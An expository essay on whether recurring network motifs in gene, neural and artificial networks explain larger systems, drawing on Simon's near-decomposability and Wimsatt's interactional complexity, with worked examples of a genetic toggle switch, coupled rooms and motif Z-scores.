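# Whether small circuit motifs explain the behaviour of larger networks: decomposition and interactional complexity

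## The question and the terms it needs

Genes switch one another on and off, neurons excite and inhibit one another, and the artificial neural networks behind today's AI systems pass numbers from unit to unit. Researchers in all three fields have tried to explain these networks by finding small, recurring wiring patterns, working out what each one does, and explaining the whole from the patterns and their connections. Biologists call such a pattern a network motif, and the general method is called decomposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Systems and Synthetic Biology* (2017) credits decomposition, together with the practice of locating each operation in a particular part, with much of the success of molecular biology. The dispute is over whether decomposition can explain large networks, where a part may behave differently once the rest of the network acts on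 it.

### Two genes that store one bit

Two genes are enough to show the difficulty. Gene X makes a protein that switches gene Y off, and gene Y makes a protein that switches X off. We can treat each gene as either on (1) or off (0) and write the state of the pair as (X,Y). The rule for each gene is that it is on if the other is off.

At (1,0) and (0,1), the rules leave both genes unchanged. At (0,0), either gene can switch on, and whichever does so first keeps the other off. At (1,1), either gene can switch off, and whichever does so first lets the other stay on. So the pair always ends in (1,0) or (0,1) and stays there. It can store one bit, which is why Bollenbach (2023), in *Genetic toggle switch*, compares it to a flip-flop in electronics.

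All this assumes that the genes change one at a time. If they changed simultaneously, (0,0) would jump to (1,1) and back forever. The biologist René Thomas ruled this out because a protein takes a variable time to appear or disappear, so two delays are unlikely to be exactly equal. *Boolean Models of Biosurfactants Production in Pseudomonas fluorescens* repeats his argument.

If we add a gene Z whose protein also represses Y, and hold Z on, Y's rule becomes "on only if X and Z are both off". That condition is never met, so Y stays off whatever X does.

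| Present state (X,Y) | Next state, Z off | Next state, Z held on |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | no change | no change |
| (0,1) | no change | (0,0) |
| (0,0) | (1,0) or (0,1) | (1,0) |
| (1,1) | (1,0) or (0,1) | (1,0) or (0,1) |

As long as Z is on, every path ends in (1,0), so the pair has no memory, even though X and Y still repress each other exactly as before. When Z is switched off again, both stable states return, but the pair stays at (1,0) whatever it held earlier. A pulse of Z can therefore be used to write a bit.

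In the three-gene network, each gene is a *node* and each influence is a *directed edge*, an arrow with a positive sign for activation or a negative sign for repression. A *subgraph* is a selection of nodes together with the edges among them, such as X and Y with their two edges. *Feedback* exists wherever a chain of edges leads from a node back to itself, and the sign of this loop is the product of the signs of its edges. Two repressions make a positive loop, because a rise in X lowers Y, and less Y lets X rise further. *Dynamical roles of biological regulatory circuits* (Thieffry, 2007) reviews two rules that Thomas proposed and mathematicians later proved for several classes of model. A network needs a positive loop to have more than one stable state, and it needs a negative loop to oscillate indefinitely. However, neither loop guarantees the corresponding behaviour. With Z on, for example,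 the X–Y–Z network has only one stable state despite its positive loop.

Comet, Noual and colleagues (2013), in *On Circuit Functionality in Boolean Networks*, turned this into a definition. In one of their senses, a loop is "functional" for a given set of fixed values of the components outside it if it behaves exactly as it would alone. The X–Y loop is functional in this sense when Z is 0 but not when Z is 1. Outside input also affects a loop's behaviour in models that do not treat genes as switches that flip in arbitrary order. Using one such model, *Open Regulatory Networks and Modularity* (2009) finds that a positive two-node loop has two stable states when a constant input is at one level and only one when it is at the opposite level, and that an oscillating input can make the loop oscillate.

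### The same pair in a living cell

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA and then, usually, translates into a protein. Some proteins, called transcription factors, bind to another gene's promoter, the DNA near the start of that gene. There they either help the copying machinery begin (activation) or hinder it (repression). *Bifurcations and multistability in inducible three-gene toggle switch networks* (2025) notes that some transcription factors repress at one promoter and activate at another, so the sign, activation or repression, belongs to the edge between two genes rather than to the protein.

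Describing genes as on or off is an idealisation. In *Logistic Gene Regulatory Networks*, Belgacem (2026) stresses that genes are never fully silent, and models repression as an S-shaped curve in which production falls smoothly as the repressor accumulates. A *steady state* is a pair of concentrations at which production balances loss. It is stable if the concentrations return to it after a small disturbance. For two identical genes, Belgacem derives a single condition for memory, ρλ > 4, where λ is the steepness of the curve and ρ is the ratio of maximal production to the rate of loss.

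Suppose both genes are in balance at half their maximal output, where the slope of the curve is λ/4. A small excess of X lowers Y's steady level by ρλ/4 times that excess, and the shortfall in Y raises X by ρλ/4 times the shortfall. If ρλ/4 is greater than 1, the excess grows and the pair settles into one of two unequal states. If it is less than 1, the excess dies away and the same wiring has only one stable state, the balanced one.

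Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000), in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, built the pair in bacteria, on small rings of DNA called plasmids, with a fluorescent protein to show which gene was on. They split one culture in two, gave one half a chemical that disables one of the repressors, and washed it out after six hours. Both halves then kept their separate states for another 22 hours without any further signal. But the team built six variants of the switch, with the same arrangement of parts and different rates of protein production, and only five could hold both states. The sixth, pIKE105, always returned to the same state, probably because one of its repressors was too weak for the promoter it had to control.

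### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that motifs explain networks may mean any of three things. *Recurrence* is the claim that a pattern appears repeatedly. *Constancy* is the claim that it does the same thing wherever it appears. *Composition* is the claim that the whole network's behaviour follows from such patterns, their known functions and the connections between them. Uri Alon, a leading motif researcher, moved quickly from recurrence towards composition in the abstract of his review *Network motifs* (2007), writing that the same patterns occur in organisms from bacteria to humans, "suggesting that they serve as basic building blocks". That inference also requires constancy, which recurrence does not establish.

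Harlapur, Duddu and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Resilience of Mutually Repressing Motifs Embedded in Larger Networks*, count mutual repression among the most frequently observed motifs. One natural example is the pair PU.1 and GATA1, which steers blood stem cells towards one of two lineages. Yet pIKE105 has the same wiring and no memory. Harlapur and colleagues also placed a mutually repressing pair in 1,200 simulated random networks. When the pair had no incoming edges from the rest of the network, the two genes opposed each other as strongly as they do in isolation (a correlation of −0.83). As incoming edges multiplied, the opposition weakened and cases with two stable states became rarer. A pair's surroundings can also add a stable state. In the model of *Emergence of qualitative states in synthetic circuits driven by ultrasensitive growth feedback*, the pair slows the growth of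 its host cell, growth dilutes the pair's proteins, and this feedback produces a third stable state.

Even within a single network, it can be unclear whether a motif always has the same function. The network behind the epithelial–mesenchymal transition, in which anchored cells become mobile, contains two mutual-repression loops. Singh, Bhattacharya and Raman (2026), in *Network hypermotifs in biological systems*, describe two competing models of it. In one, both loops are two-state switches. In the other, one loop is a three-state switch and the second only filters noise.

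Constancy can also hold while composition fails. A network could contain ten copies of the X–Y pair, none of which receives an edge from outside, and every copy would store a bit. It could also contain a single ring of three genes, each of which represses the next, and the ring's output could time cell division. Three repressions make a negative loop, which in Thieffry's on/off version cycles endlessly through six states. The ring occurs only once, so it is not a motif, and complete knowledge of the ten pairs would not explain the rhythm it produces.

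Comet and colleagues give a less obvious case. They constructed a network of three on/off components with two stable states, all off and all on, which give it a memory. No positive loop in the network is functional in the sense above. Five positive loops operate at once in each stable state, and no single loop accounts for the memory.

Composition can succeed even when constancy fails. The X–Y–Z example violates constancy, but anyone who knows the three rules can still work out the behaviour of the whole in a minute. They just can't take the shortcut of recognising "mutual repression" and writing down "memory". Any network's behaviour follows trivially from all of its nodes and rules. Composition matters because it would spare researchers that full calculation, which quickly becomes unmanageable as networks grow. Three on/off genes have 8 joint states, and 300 have about 10^90. Composition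 also faces a problem that the philosopher William Wimsatt called interactional complexity. Causal interactions may run between parts that belong to different ways of dividing a system, such as its anatomy and its physiology, so that nobody can solve the system's problems using only one of those divisions.

The answer matters for biology, neuroscience and AI. Engineers who design gene circuits would like standard parts that work in any cell, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports continuing debate over whether living cells allow this. A wiring diagram of a brain explains behaviour only to the extent that wiring determines function. Someone who checks an AI model by finding the circuit that produces a certain answer needs to know whether that circuit does the same job on untested inputs.

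### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses along a fibre. At a synapse, where the fibre meets another neuron, a pulse usually releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving cell more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely to fire (inhibition). Some synapses are electrical and pass current directly. In a network diagram, the neurons are the nodes and the synapses are the edges, and some edges are much stronger than others.

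An artificial neural network works in a loosely similar way. Each *unit* holds a number, and each connection multiplies the number passing along it by a *weight*. A positive weight resembles activation, and a negative weight resembles repression. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the sum (often one that turns negative totals into zero) and passes on the result. Units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve.

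*Topological Generalizations of network motifs* reports that gene networks, networks of neurons and some electronic circuits share many of the same motifs, but that copies of a shared motif can combine into different larger structures in different networks. *Emergence of dynamic properties in network hypermotifs* uses one family of equations for gene, signalling and neuronal networks, and notes that social and linguistic networks need different assumptions. Artificial networks also need some different assumptions. In most of today's large models, the edges run strictly forward during a single pass, so there is no feedback within the pass and nothing like the two-gene memory can form there. A language model does have a loop through the text, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

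### Motif, circuit, module

A *motif* is a small wiring pattern that recurs, such as mutual repression. In gene networks, the pattern must also occur more often than in randomised versions of the same network, and whether it does depends on the method of randomisation. A *circuit* is a specific set of connected parts to which researchers attribute a specific behaviour, such as the one on the plasmid that kept its state for 22 hours. One circuit may contain several motifs. Some writers on gene logic, including Thieffry and Comet, also use "circuit" for any feedback loop, whatever it does.

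A *module* is a part of a system that works largely independently of the rest. The literature uses the term loosely. *Topology of molecular interaction networks* defines modules as subgraphs with unusually dense links among their own nodes, and calls its definition deliberately vague. Counting links is enough to find such a subgraph but not to show that it works independently, which has to be tested. The X–Y pair is a module as long as nothing outside acts on it. Once Z can override it, the pair is no longer a module, though it is still an example of the motif.

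### Ablation

All three fields share a test called *ablation*, which means removing or neutralising a component and seeing what changes. Geneticists delete or block a gene. Neuroscientists destroy a neuron with a laser or silence it temporarily. AI researchers set a unit's output to zero, or to its average value, and run the model again.

*Multistable and dynamic CRISPRi-based synthetic circuits* gives a clear example of the mutually repressing pair, built with CRISPRi, a technique in which a short guide RNA directs a blocking protein to a chosen gene. A chemical signal set the cells' state, and most cells kept that state after the signal was gone. A different signal flipped them to the opposite state, which they also kept. Control circuits without one of the two repressors did not show this memory, so both repressors are necessary for it in that circuit under those conditions.

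The X–Y–Z network illustrates why the restriction matters. When Z is on, deleting Y has no visible effect, since Y was already off and X stays on. When Z is off, the same deletion destroys the memory, but if the pair is at (1,0), an experimenter will notice the loss only when they try to set it to (0,1) and fail. Deleting Z while it is on gives the pair a second stable state, yet it would be odd to conclude that Z exists to prevent memory. An ablation shows that a component matters to some behaviour in some setting. Finding out what the component does there, and whether it does the same elsewhere, takes further experiments.

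## 1962–1994: Near-decomposability and Wimsatt's two kinds of complexity

Researchers can't run such experiments on every part of a large network in every setting, so it matters whether they can safely study some parts in isolation. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the best-known condition for doing so in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system complex if it has many parts whose interactions make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer, even from full knowledge of the parts and the laws of their interaction. Simon wrote that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist", meaning that someone can believe the parts determine the behaviour of the whole and still have to study the whole in practice.

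### Hierarchies and watchmakers

Simon argued that complexity usually takes the form of hierarchy, by which he meant a system made up of subsystems, which are made up of smaller subsystems, down to whatever level an investigator chooses to treat as elementary. Cells, for example, make up tissues, and tissues make up organs. Hierarchy in this sense does not require a chain of command. He proposed identifying subsystems by finding parts that interact intensely. In most physical and biological systems these parts are also close together, but he noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. An anatomist who groups neurons by position may therefore miss groups that interact intensely.

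Simon told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why hierarchies are so common. Each builds watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting both by telephone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

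Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 each time a part is added. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without interruption, and the probability of that is 0.99^1000, or about 44 in a million. Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, 10 larger and one final), but each attempt has a 0.99^10, or about 0.9, probability of success. Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

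According to reading questions from MIT, Simon's calculation is off by a factor of two, and the computer scientist Nancy Lynch pointed out the error. Simon counted each of Hora's attempts as five parts' worth of work, although nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts. If q is the chance of adding a part undisturbed, completing an unbroken run of n parts takes (q^−n − 1)/(1 − q) additions on average. That comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of roughly 2,000.

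Simon warned against taking the number seriously. He concluded that complex biological forms appear much sooner if there are stable intermediate forms. Evolution needs no watchmaker for this, because parts come together at random and the stable combinations last long enough to join others.

But the parable is about how a system is assembled, while decomposition is about how it operates. A subassembly that once held together by itself may come to depend on its neighbours over a long time. Simon's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect parts within parts, but a much weaker one to expect that each part still works independently.

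Another of his examples shows how much easier a problem becomes when its parts are independent. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who must guess the whole combination at once will need about 50 billion billion tries on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 tries. Similarly, if 300 on/off genes fell into 100 groups of three with no influence between groups, 100 tables of eight states each would describe them all, instead of a single table of about 10^90 states.

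### Four rooms in a row

Few groups of parts are that isolated from one another. Simon therefore introduced the *nearly decomposable* system, in which the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible. He stated that in the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the short-run behaviour of the others. In the long run, each depends only on the aggregate behaviour of the others, such as their averages. He illustrated the idea with heat spreading through a building, and took the mathematics from a paper he had published with Albert Ando the year before.

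Four rooms in a row can illustrate both propositions. Their outer walls are perfectly insulated, and heat flows between neighbouring rooms in proportion to the difference in temperature. The constant of proportionality is 1 between rooms 1 and 2 and between rooms 3 and 4. It is k between rooms 2 and 3, where k starts at 0.01.

- dT₁/dt = T₂ − T₁
- dT₂/dt = (T₁ − T₂) + k(T₃ − T₂)
- dT₃/dt = k(T₂ − T₃) + (T₄ − T₃)
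- dT₄/dt = T₃ − T₄

If room 1 is warmer than room 2, room 1 cools and room 2 warms at the same speed, so the gap between them closes at a rate of about 2. The gap between the two pairs closes far more slowly. Heat crosses the middle wall at 0.01 times that gap, and two rooms share each loss or gain, so each pair's average moves at 0.005 times the gap and the gap closes at a rate of about 0.01. The exact decay rates are 2 and 1 + k ± √(1 + k²), which for k = 0.01 gives 0.00995, 2 and 2.01.

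If we raise k to 1, the rates become 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The slowest process is then only about 3.4 times slower than the next one, instead of about 200 times slower.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| k = 0.01, time 3 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| k = 0.01, time 70 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| k = 1, time 3 | 15.3 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 12.8 |

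Someone who studied each pair alone would predict that the first settles at 20 degrees and the second at 8. With the weak middle wall, that prediction is off by about 0.2 degrees at time 3. From then on, one thermometer per pair is enough, because each pair affects the other only through its average. With k = 1, the same prediction is off by about 5 degrees, and the pairs never settle internally before the difference between them disappears.

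In both cases, a diagram of the rooms has four nodes in a row, with an edge between each pair of neighbours. The two cases differ only in the strength of one edge. So we cannot tell from a wiring diagram that leaves out strengths whether a pair of rooms, or a pair of genes, is a module.

Simon accepted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, but he thought they were common in nature. He had a good example in chemistry, where the covalent bonds within a molecule have energies of about 80–100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that often link molecules. Economies fit less well. He found clusters of closely linked industries but had to make an exception for consumption, which is strongly linked to most of the other clusters.

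Other writers doubt that near-decomposability is so widespread. The blog post *Complex systems* gives the example of a city, where crime, school attendance and property values result from many separate processes that interact heavily but weren't designed to fit together. An introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity* says that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon could only hope these matter less.

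In a passage quoted in the reading notes *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, Simon suggests that complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and computation than we have. If he is right, scientists are working with a biased sample, and the many nearly decomposable systems in textbooks are weak evidence about how common such systems are.

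### Sums, circuits and evolved systems

In 1970 the biologist Richard Levins sorted systems by how independent their parts are into three classes, which William Wimsatt (2006) quotes in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*. In an *aggregate* system, the property of interest is a statistic of the parts, such as a mean, and does not depend on direct interactions among them. In a *composed* system, such as an engineer's circuit, the connections matter, but each part keeps the properties it has in isolation. In an *evolved* system, the subsystems have evolved together, and it may be hard even to decide what they are.

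Constancy holds by definition in a composed system but is in doubt in an evolved one. A synthetic toggle switch in a bacterium belongs partly to both classes, because engineers composed the switch but the cell around it evolved.

Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, turned the idea of an aggregate into a test. According to a review of his collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a property of a system is *aggregative* if it meets four conditions: swapping parts leaves the property unchanged, adding or removing parts changes only its amount, taking the system apart and regrouping the pieces makes no difference to it, and the parts' contributions simply add up.

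Mass meets all four of Wimsatt's conditions for aggregativity, while the memory of two mutually repressing genes meets none. The pIKE105 switch lacked memory, probably because one repressor was too weak for its promoter. Adding a third repressor to form a ring turns the memory circuit into an oscillator. If the two genes stop affecting each other, the memory is lost, and neither gene stores part of it on its own.

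Wimsatt calls a property *emergent* if it fails any of the conditions. He means only that the property depends on how the parts are organised, although the word often suggests that nobody can explain the property from the parts. His example is an electronic oscillator, made by connecting an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way. None of these components oscillates alone, but one can derive the frequency from their properties and connections using a standard theory.

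By this definition almost everything interesting is emergent, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it too broad. He objects that a chain of amplifiers fails the swapping condition even though each amplifier's behaviour is perfectly regular. He would reserve the word "emergent" for systems with feedback, and especially for those in which nobody can predict even the parts' own properties without knowing their context. This narrower class is the troubling one for motif researchers. They already study how a motif is arranged, so a function that depends on the arrangement poses no special problem, but a function that changes while the arrangement stays the same does.

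Researchers can also easily mistake an approximate sum for a real one. The notes to Wimsatt's 2006 paper give an example from genetics, where researchers can sometimes treat many genes as a sum of single genes if selection is weak and the population is close to a particular equilibrium. He compares generalising from such conditions to fitting a straight line to a small stretch of a curve and concluding that the whole curve is straight.

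### Perspectives and the two complexities

Everything so far assumes that we know what the parts are. In the four rooms, the walls mark the parts, but an organism can be divided into parts in several ways. Wimsatt (1974) started from this problem in *Complexity and Organization*, which aimed to explain how an in-principle reductionist could come to behave as a pragmatic holist. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who had attended Levins's seminar on complexity with Wimsatt, had worked on a related problem in a 1971 paper on what he called "articulation of parts" explanations. Kauffman treated different ways of dividing an organism as competing starting points for models, whereas Wimsatt treated them as partial descriptions that investigators have to combine.

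Wimsatt called each way of dividing a system a *perspective*. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt (1994) describes a perspective as a set of variables used to divide a system into parts and account systematically for some of its behaviour. Anatomy, physiology and genetics are perspectives on an organism. Each is enough by itself to solve certain problems, but nobody thinks that any of them describes the organism completely. They also can't be arranged as levels, one above another. Wimsatt says it makes no sense to ask whether anatomical features consist of physiological processes or the other way round.

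*Descriptive complexity* depends on how the parts identified from different perspectives line up. A brick wall is descriptively simple because sorting its material by chemistry, density or colour gives the same parts each time, bricks and mortar. Parts may also nest, as when a cell is a single part in one description and a whole system of molecules in another. A system is descriptively complex when the parts overlap without matching or nesting. For example, a physiologist treats the control of blood sugar as one part of the body, and it involves the pancreas, the liver and the muscles. An anatomist treats the pancreas as one part, but the pancreas also makes digestive enzymes, so neither part contains the other.

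A system has *interactional complexity* to the extent that variables in one perspective act on variables in another, so that solving its problems takes information from both. Either kind of complexity can occur without the other. A country's postal districts and river basins overlap irregularly, but delivering letters doesn't require information about the rivers. Temperature and humidity may divide a building into exactly the same rooms and still affect each other, since warm air dries wet walls and evaporation cools them.

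A system is interactionally complex if explaining its behaviour requires variables from more than one field, however few interactions it has. The toggle switch that gains a third stable state by slowing its host cell's growth has only two genes, but it is interactionally complex because its behaviour depends on both gene regulation and cell growth. A network of 300 genes that all regulate one another, with nothing else in the cell affecting them, would not be interactionally complex. Working out its behaviour might be hopeless in practice, but every variable in the calculation would belong to genetics.

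Whether a system counts as simple or complex also depends on the question. Genetics is enough to tell us which protein binds to which promoter in that switch, but we need the cell's growth rate to work out how many stable states the switch has. Wimsatt accepts this, writing that a system can be simple for some purposes and complex for others.

Whether a system counts as interactionally complex also depends on how much error we tolerate when we ignore interactions between perspectives. Similarly, in Simon's account, how many systems count as nearly decomposable depends on how good an approximation we demand. If growth changed protein levels by 1 per cent, most experimenters would ignore the change and treat the genes as a closed system, although someone working close to the point where a stable state appears might not be able to. Interactional complexity therefore comes in degrees, and we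 learn little from calling a system "interactionally complex" unless we know the problem and the error we are willing to accept.

### Why functions are hard to locate

If causes cross between perspectives, assigning a function to a place becomes risky. Even in the oscillator, removing either the inductor or the capacitor stops the oscillation. An experimenter who assumed that a lost function must have been located in the missing part would attribute the whole oscillation to each component in turn. Wimsatt (1997), in *Functional Organization*, calls such mistaken inferences about function "functional localization fallacies".

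Some of these errors come from ignoring the surroundings. Wimsatt points out that fitness is a relation between an organism and its environment, though biologists often speak of it as a property of the organism or even of a gene. The same gene may help its carrier in one climate and harm it in another. Calling a motif a memory can mislead in the same way if its two genes store a bit only when a third gene is off.

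He does not conclude that researchers should stop locating functions. In his 1994 paper he looks for a middle position between claims about a single instance and claims about every possible one: a generalisation that holds over a range of contexts, with exceptions. If one pair of genes in one cell is a memory, we can't infer anything about the next cell, but it is also false that mutual repression is always a memory. Wimsatt admits that the limits of the range are uncertain. Motif research can work with this form of constancy, but researchers then have to find out where the range ends, which is a lot of work.

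### From levels to thickets

The 1994 paper places these ideas on a scale of increasing disorder. *Levels of organisation*, such as atoms, molecules and cells, are at the orderly end. Things at one level are usually of similar size and interact mostly with one another. Size alone accounts for some of this. For example, a dust grain and a bacterium both jitter in water as molecules strike them, though they have little in common besides their size. Wimsatt comes closest to defining levels when he calls them peaks of regularity and predictability among all the possible ways of organising matter. Simple theories work at these levels, which is why theories cluster there.

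Levels become less distinct as systems become more complex. Organisms benefit from useful information at any level, and their predators and prey benefit from being hard to predict. The human eye, for example, can detect a single photon, and about ten photons, suitably arranged in space and time, are enough to carry information. A microscopic event can therefore change what a whole animal does, whereas in a simpler system it would have averaged out. When parts no longer nest neatly and investigators can't assign every process to one level, they have to use perspectives that cut across levels.

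Wimsatt locates the trouble between the scale of molecules and that of the whole organism, where anatomy, physiology and genetics draw different boundaries and nobody can say which parts make up which. At either end of this range, biologists from every perspective agree: the organism consists of molecules, and they can all identify which organism is under study. This matters for motifs because gene circuits and neural circuits lie in the middle.

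If too many problems need several perspectives at once, even the boundaries between perspectives break down. Wimsatt calls the result a *causal thicket*. Researchers then argue about which discipline a problem belongs to, how to define its key terms, and whether they can divide the system at all. He thought neurophysiology, psychology and social life were mostly thickets, though occasionally a problem is local enough to study at one level or from one perspective.

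The scale classifies systems by their kind of complexity, and evolution does not necessarily move them along it. Wimsatt notes that selection sometimes favours modularity and near-decomposability. Biologists therefore cannot assume that an old or intricate system is a thicket, just as Simon could not assume that it was a hierarchy.

A weakness in the idea of a thicket, which Wimsatt partly concedes, is that disputes among researchers cannot alone show that a system is one. He expects thickets to produce endless disputes over methods and concepts, but he allows that the cause may lie either in the world or in researchers' poor concepts. To show that a system is a thicket, someone would have to measure the interactions, as with the wall between rooms 2 and 3, and find that the strong ones cross every boundary anyone has proposed.

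### Reduction as a fallible tool

Wimsatt still recommends looking for reductive explanations, which for him explain a system's behaviour by a mechanism, in terms of its parts and their interactions. He regards the search as a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that saves effort but does not guarantee a correct answer. According to the notes to the 2006 paper, heuristics work best for the purpose they were designed for and fail systematically. Because the errors form a pattern, investigators can learn from them.

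His best example, retold in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, comes from genetics. Early in the twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan and Alfred Sturtevant assumed that genes lie in a line along a chromosome, and that two genes are separated more often during reproduction the further apart they are. For genes A, B and C in that order, the frequency of separation for A and C should then equal the sum of the frequencies for A and B and for B and C. In the data it was sometimes lower, especially for distant genes, because a chromosome can cross over twice between A and C, and the second exchange hides the first. The way the simple sum failed revealed something about the chromosome that researchers using a vaguer model would have missed.

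Reduction can also look more successful than it was. When an explanation in terms of a system's own parts fails, researchers often widen the boundary to include whatever was interfering, and then explain the larger system. In the earlier three-gene example, they would add Z to X and Y to explain the lost memory. Wimsatt counts this as a success for reduction at the larger scale, but insists that the account in terms of the original system has still failed. Decomposing a network into motifs saves less work the more often investigators have to widen the boundary. It still saves a great deal if they need only one more gene, but none if they need the whole cell each time. Wimsatt also catalogued ways in which reductionist habits bias research, most of which involve neglecting a system's surroundings.

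In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson examined decomposition and localisation, which their subtitle calls "scientific research strategies". *Decomposition* here means splitting what a system does into simpler operations, and *localisation* means assigning each operation to a part. Researchers can decompose a system correctly but localise its operations wrongly. In the oscillator, for example, "store energy" and "release energy" are sensible operations, but "oscillate" belongs to no component. Bechtel and Richardson discuss Levins's three classes early in the book, and Wimsatt credits them with the fuller treatment of what happens when localisation fails.

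Their example is the connectionist model, an early form of today's artificial neural networks. In many such models, each unit contributes a little to many responses, and each response depends on many units. Removing one unit may make every response slightly worse without abolishing any, so a researcher can't use the result to assign that unit an operation of its own. The interactions that matter are spread across the whole network, so the researcher may not find any near-decomposable groups of units. Wimsatt reports that some connectionists expected this to be true of every interesting mental property.

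## 2002–2024: Counting motifs and asking whether they are more than chance

Some biologists were more hopeful about decomposing cells than the connectionists were about decomposing minds. In 1999 the geneticist Leland Hartwell and three colleagues called for a "modular cell biology", which would explain what a cell does through modules of many interacting molecules instead of single genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers hoped to find small functional units like the modules in electronic networks. To do so, they needed a way to recognise these units in a diagram with hundreds of genes.

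In *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (2002), Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues in Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel searched the bacterium's known gene regulation for patterns that occur far more often than chance would produce. They reasoned that such patterns probably do something useful. Later that year, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues extended the search to brains, food webs and electronics in *Network motifs: Simple building blocks of complex networks*.

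### From a wiring diagram to a Z score

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw the network as a directed graph. In the *E. coli* graph each node is an operon, a run of neighbouring genes that the cell copies together. There are 424 operons and 577 interactions. Leaving out the 58 cases in which a transcription factor regulates its own operon gives 519 edges.
2. Count every connected subgraph of three nodes, which can take 13 forms, and of four nodes, which can take 199.
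3. Randomise the network. Pick two edges, A → B and C → D, and swap their ends to get A → D and C → B, unless one of those edges already exists. Repeat until the wiring is well mixed. Every node keeps its number of incoming edges (its in-degree) and of outgoing edges (its out-degree).
4. Count the subgraphs again in the randomised network, and do the same for about 1,000 such networks.
5. For each subgraph, compute Z = (observed count − random mean) / random standard deviation.

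In a *feed-forward loop*, X regulates Y, and both regulate Z. The real network has 40 of these loops, and the randomised networks have 7 ± 3. These counts give a Z-score of (40 − 7)/3 = 11. The published value is 10, and the difference arises because the printed counts are rounded.

Step 3 matters because a few transcription factors regulate many operons. If such a factor also regulates a second factor, the two will often share targets by chance. An online *Book Review* of Alon's textbook on biological circuits cites a much lower random count, 1.7 ± 1.3, compared with 42 real loops. That is close to (519/424)³, or about 1.8, the number expected if edges were placed at random without preserving degrees. With the review's baseline, Z would be 31. So even for the best-known motif, the choice of random network changes Z by a factor of three.

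Milo and colleagues called a subgraph a motif if fewer than 1 per cent of randomised networks contained as many copies as the real one. Their supplement also requires at least four copies that share no nodes, and a real count more than 10 per cent above the random mean. For four-node patterns, they also held all the three-node counts fixed in the randomised networks, because a network with many feed-forward loops will also have many four-node patterns that contain one.

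| Network | Three-node motifs | Four-node motifs |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in *E. coli* and yeast | Feed-forward loop | Bi-fan (two nodes both act on the same two others) |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | Feed-forward loop | Bi-fan; bi-parallel (X acts on Y and Z, and both act on W) |
| Seven food webs | Chain (X eats Y, Y eats Z), in five of them | Bi-parallel, in all seven |
| Forward-logic chips | Feed-forward loop | Bi-fan; bi-parallel |
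| Digital fractional multipliers | Three-node feedback loop | Bi-fan; four-node feedback loop |
| Web pages in one domain | Three patterns with two-way links | Not reported |

Milo and colleagues suggested that networks of genes, neurons and logic chips share motifs because they all process information, whereas food webs carry energy. But the strength of the evidence varies a lot. The worm has 125 feed-forward loops against 90 ± 10 at random, an excess of about 40 per cent, while *E. coli* has nearly six times the random number. In Little Rock Lake, one of the five food webs, the chain occurs 3,219 times against 3,120 ± 50 at random, which is less than the 10 per cent excess the paper requires.

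The table doesn't include the mutually repressing pair, which other researchers count among the most common motifs. Shen-Orr and colleagues found no feedback loops among the *E. coli* operons, apart from factors that regulate themselves, so the pair never occurs in the data set that made motifs famous. This absence isn't significant, because most of their randomised networks had no feedback loops either. The bacterium does have many feedback loops that work by means other than transcription.

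Z is also a poor measure of how important a motif is, because it grows with the network. Three of the multiplier circuits have 122, 252 and 512 nodes, and contain 10, 20 and 40 three-node feedback loops. Their randomised versions have about 1 ± 1 at every size. Z therefore rises from 9 to 18 to 38, although the number of loops per node is about the same in all three. To correct for this, Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, divided each subgraph's Z by the square root of the sum of all the squared Zs, which leaves only the relative sizes. They compared the resulting profiles across networks and found families of otherwise unrelated networks whose profiles were very similar.

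### Chance, but which kind?

A high Z means that a pattern is more common than the degrees alone would make it, but the cause need not be natural selection. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) showed this in *Comment on "Network Motifs"* by placing 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and connecting them at random, with a probability that fell with distance. They then ran the standard test against 2,000 randomised versions of the network. The feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel, which Milo and colleagues had reported as motifs in the worm, were all significantly over-represented.

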